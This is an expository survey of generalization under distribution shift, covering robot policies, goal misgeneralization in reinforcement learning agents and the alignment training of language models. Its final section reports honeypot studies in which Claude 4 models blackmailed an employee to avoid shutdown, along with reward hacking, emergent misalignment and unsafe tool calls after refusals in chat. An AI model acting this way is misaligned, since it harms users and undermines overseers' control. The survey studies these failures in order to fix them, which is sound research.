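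The method protects only against changes in the factor it describes. When the simulator randomized the scene's appearance, VersaCamVLA scored 23.0% and π0.5 scored 21.6%. The method also needs calibrated cameras, so someone at the factory would have to measure the new camera's position and enter it. Han and colleagues do not report how well the policy performs when that measurement is wrong, and measurement error would be a new unvaried factor.

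### Letting the policy find out for itself

A robot can also infer the camera's position from its own movements. If the arm moves 10 centimetres to the left and the gripper shifts by fewer pixels than usual, the camera is probably further away. *Reflective VLA* (Lian, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives a policy up to seven recent examples of what it saw, what it did and what it saw afterwards.

On LIBERO-Plus tasks with a moved camera, history helped only when it included the results of earlier actions. A policy without history succeeded 90.0% of the time, compared with 89.1% for one given earlier images and actions, and 95.7% for one also given the results of those actions. Success with a new starting pose rose from 50.0% to 72.9%.

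The policies had probably trained on altered scenes, so these figures do not belong in the table of later scores. Under camera changes, Lian's policy without history scores almost 20 points more than Wang's π0.5, on which it is modelled. The baseline that Lian's team call OpenVLA-OFT also has exactly the same scores as Fei's retrained version. The comparison between the policies with and without history is still fair, because both used the same data.

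Lian and colleagues trained policies for a real robot on demonstrations from ten camera positions, then tested them from five new positions in the same general areas. The policy without history put an object into a box in 32% of trials and into a small bowl in 16%. The policy with history succeeded in 76% of box trials and 64% of bowl trials. Each figure comes from 25 trials, but gaps this large are hard to explain by luck. Ten positions were enough to teach the policy how to work out a new one only when it had history.

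### Showing the task once

The best score in the table comes from an agent, a language model that plans the task and calls other programs to carry it out. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra as the planner. The agent finds objects with a separate vision program, converts their position in the image into a point in space, moves the arm with ordinary software and calls a version of π0.5 for grasping. The conversion requires the camera's position, so this agent, like VersaCamVLA, gets geometric information that an ordinary VLA model has to infer.

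Bao's team then gave the agent one demonstration of each task, recorded in the original scene. The agent first looks at still frames and an outline of the steps. While working, it can call up a short clip of the step it is on. In one case from a related benchmark, the gripper closed on top of a coffee pot and failed. The agent watched the clip of that grasp, saw the demonstrator take the pot by its handle, found the handle in its own camera image and tried again. Because the agent took only the method from the demonstration and located the handle with its own cameras, it did not matter that the two scenes differed.

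With the demonstration, the agent succeeded at 115 of the 120 tasks, up from 104 (86.7%) without it, so most of its robustness comes from the way it divides the work. Bao and colleagues warn against comparing their scores with the public leaderboard. Their 120 tasks are a small sample, mostly from the two hardest of five levels, and each kind of change has only 17 or 18 tasks, so one failure moves the score for that kind by about six points. Still, a sample weighted towards hard tasks is unlikely to overstate the agent's performance.

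How the agent receives the demonstration also matters. On the related benchmark's long tasks, with object positions swapped, the agent succeeded 72% of the time without a demonstration, 66% after receiving the whole video and 84% when it could call up clips.

Working around a fixed factor this way requires running a large language model at many points during each task, and the developer needs a demonstration of every task. The method also would not help with an error in the robot's own mechanics. When the agent failed, it usually kept watching clips of the same step without being able to perform it.

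### Random forces in place of named factors

All these methods depend on someone knowing that the camera or the task may change. For errors in a simulator's physics, one alternative requires much less knowledge. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, left the simulator's parameters fixed and pushed every moving part with small random forces at each time step. They found that on three real-robot tasks (reaching, pushing and sliding), this worked at least as well as randomizing the parameters.

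A force can stand in for many errors because physical errors mostly show up as wrong accelerations. Suppose a simulated part has mass m and the motor pushes it with force τ. In the simulator, with an added force f, its acceleration a follows

m·a = τ + f.

The real part is heavier by Δm and meets a friction force F that the simulator leaves out:

(m + Δm)·a = τ − F.

The two accelerations are equal if f = −Δm·a − F. If the real part is 0.5 kilograms heavier, accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and meets 0.5 newtons of friction, then f is −1.5 newtons. Worn gears, a weak motor or a dragging cable would each add another term to f, and the developer doesn't need to know which are present. A range of random forces from −2 to 2 newtons includes the right value at every moment.

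They rarely include it for long, though, whereas the real error pushes in the same direction for as long as the movement continues. Over 100 time steps, a constant 1.5 newtons adds up to 150, while 100 independent draws between −2 and 2 partly cancel and typically total about 12. Random forces probably work anyway because a policy that observes its position at every step can correct small deviations before they accumulate. But they give the policy nothing stable to identify. A policy with memory, like Peng's, can adapt to a heavy puck only if the puck stays heavy for the whole episode.

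Random forces have the practical advantage of needing fewer parameters. Randomizing the physics meant setting ranges for 31 to 67 parameters, depending on the task, while random forces needed only 7 to 13. For both methods, Valassakis and colleagues adjusted the ranges until simulated movements varied about as much as movements recorded on the real robot, and they allowed themselves at most two further adjustments after training. A team with months for tuning might get more out of randomizing the physics, so the result mainly shows that random forces are a good choice when time is short.

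Forces applied in training can't account for some errors. A force changes how the robot moves but not how it senses, so it can't imitate a noisy sensor, a late image or a camera mounted too high. Valassakis's team therefore tested a version that also added noise and delays to the observations, which required two to seven more ranges. A force also can't correct a wrong length in the model of the arm, since the gripper would be in the wrong place even at rest. Nor can it make up for missing information, which is why Xie's pacing robots still failed without an estimate of their own speed, even when training included sideways pushes.

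### Walking and running on untrained ground

A robot can succeed under a condition that never varied in training. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Joonho Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal in a simulator where all the ground was rigid. The real robot then walked through mud, snow, thick vegetation and running water without further training.

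Training did not vary the softness of the ground, but it did include hills, steps and stairs. The robot had no camera and sensed the ground only through its joint and balance sensors. A foot sinking into snow probably produces readings much like those from a foot stepping off an unexpected edge, since in both cases the leg meets resistance too late. So although mud was a new condition, many of its effects on the robot's measurements were already in the training data. Mintun's image classifiers benefited from a similar resemblance.

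The resemblance has limits. Choi, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion on Deformable Terrain*, argued that policies trained without soft ground would not manage to run on sand at high speed. They built a simplified model of the force that loose grains exert on a foot, fast enough to use in training, and varied its settings from soft beach sand to hard asphalt. Their robot, Raibo, ran along a beach at 3.03 metres per second with its feet completely buried at each step. It also ran on grass, a running track and an air mattress.

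Speed probably explains much of the difference. A walking robot whose foot sinks has time to sense it and shift its weight. A running robot has each foot on the ground only briefly and relies on the ground pushing back, so it must adjust for the sand before it has fully sensed it. The two teams used different robots and controllers, so their results do not show at what speed training on rigid ground stops being enough.

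A developer can apply the same reasoning before deployment by asking how a new condition would affect the robot's measurements and how quickly the robot would have to respond. A slow robot may be able to handle snow even if its training included no model of snow. The factory's camera fails on the first question, because nothing that varied in training affected the image in the same way.

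## Agents that learn the wrong goal because training never separated it from the right one

When the factory arm's gripper closes beside a part, anyone watching can see that it has failed. The LIBERO-Plus robots that went for the alphabet soup when asked for tomato sauce failed differently, because they could still find and reach an object but chose the wrong one. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays capable after a shift but pursues something that only coincided with the intended goal in training. "Pursues" describes behaviour and does not imply that the agent has desires.

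Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use one agent to show the difference between losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often alongside a partner that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner despite repeated penalties that it could observe, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

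Improving an agent's skills does not fix this kind of failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent with a wrong goal may do more harm if it gets better at predicting the results of its actions, because it then plans more competently for that goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right. A program can generate any number of levels with different obstacles, but it always puts the coin at the end.

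Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 game levels with a coin always at the end, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. The team counted a run as goal misgeneralization if the agent reached the end without the coin, and as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck.

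An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so the team also measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% for an agent that just moved right with random jumps. Langosco's formal definition requires the agent to act in a goal-directed way and earn low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that it does not specify how low.

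Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in only 2% of levels, or about 2,000, sharply reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. Mintun's image classifiers also learned from rare examples.

Varying the goal's position over a narrow range worked less well. In a maze game, the team trained a mouse to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the mouse learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a small region around the corner and gradually enlarged it. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The two games differ, but a few levels with the full range of positions seem to help more than many levels with a narrow range.

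It can also be hard to tell which wrong goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent had two parts, one that chose actions and one that estimated future reward. The estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when this wall was permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. The part that estimated reward had learned to associate the wall with reward, while the part that chose actions had learned to move right.

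### A shift that the agent causes itself

The experimenters moved the coin in CoinRun, but in a small grid world from Shah and colleagues, the agent itself changed the conditions when it succeeded in destroying monsters. It earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned nothing, but if a monster hit a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield were destroyed. The best strategy was to collect shields while monsters remained and then switch to apples.

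One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. When it later ran for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

A developer listing factors to vary in this game might include the number of monsters at the start but could easily leave out episode length, because it looks like a technical training setting.

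### Why the reward cannot choose between two goals

Consider two CoinRun agents, one that seeks the coin and one that seeks the end of the level:

| Level | Coin-seeking agent | Reward | End-seeking agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: pit halfway, coin at the end | Runs right, jumps the pit | 10 | Runs right, jumps the pit | 10 |
| Training: enemy near the end, coin behind it | Runs right, jumps the enemy | 10 | Runs right, jumps the enemy | 10 |
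| New: coin on a ledge halfway | Climbs to the ledge | 10 | Runs past below the ledge | 0 |

Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent according to its actions and rewards. In the training levels, both agents take the same actions and receive the same rewards, so the reward cannot distinguish them. Adding a million more levels with the coin at the end would not change that. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if two goals have the same best policies in every training situation but diverge strongly elsewhere, training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one.

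Moving the coin in a few training levels only slightly lowers the average reward of an agent that seeks the end of the level. If 2% of training levels have a moved coin and the agent misses 45% of those coins, it loses 10 × 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.09 points per level, less than 1% of the reward. A difference of about this size was evidently enough to affect training on CoinRun, but it might not be enough in other training.

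When two goals earn the same reward in training, which one the agent learns depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer goals that are simpler to recognise or that provide more frequent feedback. In one of their games, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. Training had twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful instead, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

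The bias is difficult to predict. Langosco's team trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this test was flawed because shrinking the image for the agent made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They fixed this and trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. Most still chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem.

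Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents had learned to look for the goal in one colour channel of the image. Yellow is bright in both the red and green channels, so either was enough to find the goal in training, and agents that differed only in their random seed learned to use different ones. An agent that used the green channel would prefer a green line to a red one. This explains only part of the variation between agents. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports that shape usually mattered more than colour in similar mazes with other objects. It also reports that agents retrained on a second goal still valued features of the first. A developer therefore can't rely on a rule such as "networks prefer colour", and may need to know what the agent learned earlier.

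Language models can also learn an unintended rule from correct rewards. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them with the correct answers in random positions. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and scored 26%, about chance, compared with 67% after training with shuffled answers. Larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy despite the same rewards, but size did not always help, since Llama 3.1-8B fell to 31%.

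Some of the models could still do the mathematics. In 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, the reasoning supported the right solution but the model picked the wrong option, according to a language model acting as judge. The figure was 19% under a stricter check that looked for the correct number in the reasoning. Shuffling the options in training would have removed the cause of these errors, which more practice at mathematics would not have corrected.

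### Building levels that expose the wrong goal

A developer who suspects the coin's position can simply vary it. If nobody suspects it, an algorithm could search for levels where the agent does badly. The search needs a measure of "badly" that excludes impossible levels, and *regret* provides one. For a policy π in a level L, it is the gap between the best possible score and the policy's own:

regret(π, L) = max over π′ of V(π′, L) − V(π, L),

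where V is the expected total reward. If an agent runs past a coin worth 10 points, its regret is 10. If a wall makes the coin unreachable, the best possible score is 0, and so is the regret. A *minimax regret* policy is one whose largest regret across all levels is as small as possible:

minimise over π the maximum over L of regret(π, L).

Searching for the lowest score instead of the highest regret would favour impossible levels, from which an agent learns nothing.

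The best possible score is usually unknown, so Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimate it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks: the main agent, a rival agent and an adversary that designs levels. Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary sets the level's free parameters, such as the positions of walls, the start and the goal.
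2. Both agents play the level several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the rival's best score minus the main agent's average score.
4. Training adjusts the main agent to reduce this number, and the rival and the adversary to increase it.

Both agents score zero on an impossible level, so the adversary gains nothing from it. If faster solutions score higher, the adversary gains most from the easiest level that the rival solves and the main agent doesn't, so the levels become harder as the main agent improves. Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the main agent cannot improve alone and the adversary and rival cannot improve together, the main agent has a minimax regret policy, but training may never reach such an equilibrium.

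PAIRED agents solved a human-designed maze called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and another called Maze in 18%. Agents trained with randomly placed walls solved neither. However, these tests measured navigation skill, and the goal looked the same in every maze.

### Minimax regret against wrong goals

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used minimax regret to make agents less likely to learn the wrong goal. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can do badly at the right goal there while perfectly pursuing the wrong one. No one needs to know the wrong goal or identify these levels, but the developer must be able to train on them with a correct reward.

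Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average score. It assumes that scores are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and that training stops within ε of the best possible average. If distinguishing levels make up a share p of training and p is at most ε, training can, but need not, produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. Such an agent is perfect on the other levels and can lose at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most p. With p = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, training could stop at an agent that fails on every distinguishing level, even though deployment might consist entirely of those levels.

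By the second theorem, an agent whose maximum regret is within ε of the smallest possible also scores within ε of the best possible in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. If the agent can observe everything about its level, some policy plays every level perfectly, so the smallest possible maximum regret is 0. The trained agent's regret is then at most ε in every level, including the distinguishing ones. In the example, it could lose at most 0.02 in deployment. If the agent cannot observe something important, as when the factory arm cannot sense friction, the smallest possible maximum regret may be above 0, and the bound on the trained agent's regret rises by that amount.

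Abdel Sadek's team tested this in three grid worlds modelled on Langosco's games. In the first, training usually puts the cheese in a corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the team repeated the dish's position six times in the agent's input to bias it toward the wrong goal. The third has keys and chests. The team varied the share of levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, using zero and values from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

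The experiments compared domain randomization with two methods that train more often on high-regret levels. *Prioritized level replay* draws random levels, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. *ACCEL* also makes edited copies of stored levels, for example by adding a wall.

To learn the right goal, domain randomization needed about 10% of training levels to distinguish it from the wrong one in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, every regret-based method learned the right goal at 1%. When it had the exact regret, ACCEL did so in all three games at every share above zero, even 1 in 100,000. Training took about 80 minutes in the two cheese games, compared with 40 for domain randomization, a modest increase for handling levels this rare.

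The methods were less reliable with realistic estimates of regret. One estimate used the highest score any version of the agent had achieved in a level. In the key game, agents rarely scored well by chance when chests were scarce, so this estimate missed much of the regret on distinguishing levels. As a result, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. The exact regret came from a program that solved every maze, which is rarely possible outside such small games. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) is one of several attempts to find better estimates.

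As distinguishing levels became rarer, most of the methods eventually failed because they seldom found one to store. When the original training data contained none, even exact regret did not help as long as ACCEL's edits could change only the walls and the mouse's starting position. When the edits could also move the cheese, ACCEL learned the right goal from the same data.

### What the generator cannot vary

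The last result shows that regret-based training can find a rare combination that no developer thought of and train on it thousands of times, but only if the level generator can produce it. CoinRun's generator could not put a coin in the middle of a level because its programmers had not made the coin's position a parameter, so no search over its levels would have revealed the problem. Someone who makes the position variable can also randomize it in a tenth of the levels, which takes less work than regret-based training. Regret-based training is most useful when a simulator has so many variable factors that nobody knows which combinations matter.

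Shah and colleagues doubt that developers can anticipate all the relevant variation. They give the example of an AI scheduler that learned before the pandemic to book restaurant tables for a user's meetings with friends. It might keep booking tables during the pandemic, when the user would prefer a video call. Nobody would have listed "no pandemic" among the fixed conditions of its training.

One reply is that a sufficiently open-ended generator doesn't need people to list the factors to vary. Language models can now write whole environments as program code, so they aren't limited to predefined parameters. *COvolve* (2026) has language models write both environments and policies in a competitive game, and *SPADE* (2026) trains through self-play in synthetic environments. Abdel Sadek's team add that more capable AI should be better at finding rare levels with high regret, so this defence could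 improve along with the systems it protects against. A language model asked to vary CoinRun might well move the coin, and in DrEureka, GPT-4 imitated slopes by changing gravity.

However, a generator may be able to produce a level but almost never do so. A language model trained on text about many platform games may keep putting the prize at the end, because most such games do. The rule for selecting levels can also discard the useful ones. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is infeasible to compute in complex worlds, and instead selects levels that the agent sometimes solves. If an agent always runs past a coin on a high ledge, it never solves that level, so this rule would skip the level even though the agent's regret on it is as high as possible.

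Open-ended generators probably reduce the need for a list of factors, and they will reduce it further as language models improve, but somebody still has to say what the agent should do in the new situations. For example, a program can easily generate a maze containing a red line and a yellow gem. To reward the agent correctly there, somebody has to decide whether the goal was to reach lines or yellow things, which nobody had to decide while every goal was a yellow line.

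## Alignment training of language models: which contexts and reasons to vary

Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests and behave honestly, then release them to people who connect them to email accounts, databases and other software. In 2025 Anthropic found that its safety training had hardly varied whether the model had tools, which is one of the conditions that change most in such use.

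The models concerned were the Claude 4 family. In fictional workplace stories, they could read and send a company's email. In one story, the model learned that an employee was about to shut it down and that the same employee was having an affair, and it sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. Researchers call this a *honeypot evaluation*, a constructed scenario that gives a model an opportunity to misbehave and measures how often it does. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

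1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally rewarding such behaviour.
2. The behaviour had spread from other training, such as training to improve capabilities.
3. Safety training had a gap. Nearly all of it was chat without tools, so when Claude had tools it fell back on what it had learned in *pretraining*, the initial training on vast amounts of text, which includes many stories about dangerous AI.

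The researchers concluded that the gap was largely responsible for the misbehaviour. In one honeypot, the model misbehaved more often when it was given a random name instead of Claude, so its safety training may have been partly tied to the character called Claude. Better safety examples reduced misbehaviour, and so did adding documents about well-behaved AI without changing later training. Even without these additions, a smaller model behaved better as reinforcement learning went on, which suggests that reinforcement learning was not rewarding blackmail.

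The last observation is good evidence that harmlessness training itself did not cause the bad behaviour. It is weak evidence about whether capability training did, because this run used only environments that target harmlessness. The successful remedies don't identify the cause either, since good safety examples might suppress bad behaviour wherever it came from.

A gap in safety training and a bad influence from other training can occur together. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues described models that had learned *reward hacking* (earning reward by exploiting flaws in the grading) during capability training and had begun to misbehave in other ways as a result. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misbehaviour from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests with tools, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

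Other companies' models have a similar problem. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found cases in all six models they tested where the model refused a harmful request in text but carried it out with a tool call. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models matching requests with and without tools, such as a tool for changing a student's grade. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. The model with the lowest figure rarely called tools, but every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe.

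The versions with tools also named specific tools in the request, so the wording changed along with the setting. Still, Gupta and colleagues found some evidence of what goes wrong inside the models. In each of the five models, they identified a direction of internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests, and in four, activity along this direction was weaker when tools were present. Restoring this activity to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call at all.

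### New contexts and new decisions

A developer who wants to close such a gap can broaden alignment training by varying incidental contexts or by adding new kinds of decision.

A network trained to recognise forks from pictures of forks with three or five tines on a plain table will probably recognise a four-tined fork, which lies between its training examples. It may well fail on a fork with two or six tines, even on a familiar table in familiar lighting. The developer could add pictures with patterned tablecloths, which vary an incidental context, or forks with other numbers of tines, which vary something relevant to whether an object is a fork. The developer also has to decide whether an object with two tines should count as a fork, and varying the tablecloths won't help with that decision.

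For a language model, nuisance factors might include the length of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the name of the company or a list of tools that the task doesn't need. Other factors determine what the model has to decide, such as whether to refuse a request for malware, accept its own replacement or report a colleague's fraud. Training a model to refuse malware requests in a thousand different settings doesn't teach it when to accept being switched off.

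It is not always clear which parts of a context are incidental. If a user asks for help with fraud, an unused calculator is incidental, but an email tool may not be, because a model that can contact a victim has choices that a model in a chat window lacks.

### Changing only the context

Kutasov and colleagues tested the tablecloth kind of variation almost directly. Their simple training environments covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request or an attempt to bypass the model's safeguards, with a brief system prompt or none. They then added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts, but left the user's message unchanged. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human was always in the conversation, so even the new versions had little in common with a story about an AI acting alone in a company's email system.

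They then trained an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 by reinforcement learning on several mixtures of these environments. Adding the new versions made honeypot scores improve noticeably faster. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect small but significant.

Attaching tools to training requests can matter even if the model never uses them. If every harmful request in training comes without tools, a model that refuses all harmful requests earns the same reward as one that refuses them only when it has no tools. This is the same ambiguity as in CoinRun. Attaching irrelevant tools to a few harmful requests is enough to make the two models behave differently in training.

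The experiment changed tools and system prompts together, so it can't separate their effects. Some of the system prompts also described circumstances in which the harmful request was supposedly acceptable, which made the decision itself harder, so the variation was not purely incidental. But the method takes little extra work because a developer can reuse every existing user message.

A later experiment by Dubiński and colleagues separates context from content more cleanly. It concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which a model finetuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly on unrelated questions. They found that mixing in good examples can hide this problem without removing it. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and good chat answers. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned,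 but the figure was 25% when a system prompt asked for answers in the format of a Python string.

In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) attribute this to a misleading correlation. If the bad examples are all harmful medical advice, sentences about patients and symptoms appear only with bad answers, so a model can learn to misbehave whenever a prompt sounds medical. Adding good answers to unrelated questions doesn't break this link, because those questions never mention patients.

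To break it, they added sentences in which users described their situation to ordinary safety examples, without changing the answers. For instance, a request for a packing list might begin with a remark about the user's blood pressure. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal or medical advice, with safety examples equal to 20% of that data in every case. Half of these safety examples were copies of the other half, and only the sentence attached to the copies differed between cases. The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers to broad questions that followed a sentence from the bad data's field.

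| Sentence attached to the copies | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| From everyday chats | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| From the finetuning data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Sentences from the right field worked best, but sentences from everyday conversations gave at least 70% of the benefit in each field. A developer who doesn't know which context will cause trouble can therefore gain a lot by showing in training that the model should behave the same way whatever the user's situation. However, this result comes from a single small model, and the method covers only the kinds of context that appear in the added sentences. A trigger in the output format, like the Python string, would need its own variation.

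Good behaviour also seems to carry over to some new contexts without special effort. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained agents to stay within their authorisation when breaking the rules would be advantageous. The improvement held when tasks had different names, documents and tool expressions, when the permission was worded differently, and when separate allowances for each account replaced one overall allowance. The agent also used wider permissions when it had them, so it had not simply become overly cautious.

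### Changing the decision and the reasons

Anthropic first tried the most obvious remedy, which was to train on scenarios much like the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI could have used unethical means to achieve a strong goal but didn't. Training on these transcripts had a surprisingly small effect. They then had Claude write the responses under extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect society's rules, and deleted those instructions before training. The new responses avoided the same misdeeds but also discussed why those misdeeds were wrong.

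In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. The user asks for advice about reaching a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer. The data includes no tool use and no threats to the AI. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on honeypots about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

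| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the honeypots, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, good actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

On the honeypot tests, training on the advice data worked as well as training on the largest set of honeypots, with one twenty-eighth as much text. It also did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. That result matters more, because a developer can lower a honeypot score by training on honeypots without changing much else. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the synthetic honeypots, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude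 Opus 4.5, which had not trained on the honeypots.

An AI that passes up a chance to blackmail someone in a transcript may have understood that blackmail is wrong, or it may just have continued its assigned work. The action is the same in both cases, and many of the plain responses did ignore the opportunity instead of discussing it. A response that gives reasons for declining rules out the possibility that the AI was just continuing its work.

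Anthropic's own tests suggest that the advice data was so efficient because of how its answers were rewritten, rather than because of its unfamiliar setting. In the last step of producing that data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its *constitution*, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the prompts raised it only to about 2%. The honeypot answers never went through this rewriting, so the comparison between 3 million and 85 million tokens mixes a change of setting with a change in the quality of the answers. Nobody has reported how well honeypot data would work if its answers were rewritten as carefully.

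OpenAI reached a similar result with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations that test fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, in twelve fields such as health, law and engineering. In one example, a warehouse director wants to update the software of 620 robots, most of them busy, so that their lights look brighter for a visitor. A good answer looks for a way to avoid the update or limits it to a few robots that are charging.

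The team replaced 5% of a normal training mixture with these conversations and compared the result with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. The new model scored higher on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and benefit, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines. The new model also did better on a test of deception in tool use, even though the added data didn't train good behaviour with tools.

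In a stricter version, all the added conversations were about health. The model trained on them still did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For instance, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 14% to 40%, though it still cheated often.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same varied conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the trait-trained model improved on seven. Like Anthropic's rewriting test, this suggests that exposure to new situations helps little unless the training also teaches something worth carrying over. Part of the gain came from caution, since refusals on the alignment tests rose from 13% to 24%. But the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the team compared only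 questions that neither model refused.

*SIGMA* (2026) gives a third example of chat training that improves behaviour with tools. Models trained on single-turn dilemmas, generated from a written specification of good behaviour, became safer in multi-step tasks with tools. A reward based only on rubrics for each dilemma made models less likely to help with harmful tasks, but didn't improve their behaviour in honeypots like Anthropic's. Adding a reward for following the specification improved both. Training on chat data therefore need not leave a gap between behaviour in chat and behaviour with tools. Claude 4's chat data mostly contained harmful requests from users, and learning to refuse those gives a model little practice with situations where it could misbehave without being asked to.

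Transfer between kinds of decision is still uneven. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trained models to prefer safer gambles. Where training succeeded, the preference survived changes in how the choice was presented. In Gemma models, it also carried over strongly from money to hours of computer time, but only weakly to human lives or to another person's money. The weak transfer isn't obviously a mistake. Changing whose money is at stake changes the decision itself, not just its presentation, and someone who is cautious with their own savings may reasonably apply a different standard to a friend's.

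Safe behaviour may also be inherently harder to transfer to new tasks than competence. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared models trained to imitate a safe teacher with models trained to imitate one that ignored safety. Both learned the training tasks about equally well, but the models with the safe teacher had considerably more difficulty with new tasks. The proposed explanation is that what counts as safe depends on the task in a complicated way. For example, deleting files is fine when the task is to clear a temporary folder but disastrous when it is to tidy a shared archive. A developer who only adds more examples from the same few tasks may never teach the model this dependence.

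### Documents that explain the demonstrations

Developers can also describe good behaviour to a model instead of demonstrating it. *Midtraining* comes between pretraining and the later training on conversations and tasks. In alignment midtraining, developers train the model on large numbers of generated articles, stories and other documents about how an AI should behave. They hope this will change how the model behaves in situations its safety examples don't cover.

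Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably, then on ordinary chat data. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described situations no more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user. In the blackmail test, misbehaviour fell from 65% to 19%. The 65% baseline is higher than the one in the earlier table because this test covers only blackmail and used a different model. In a smaller model, the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

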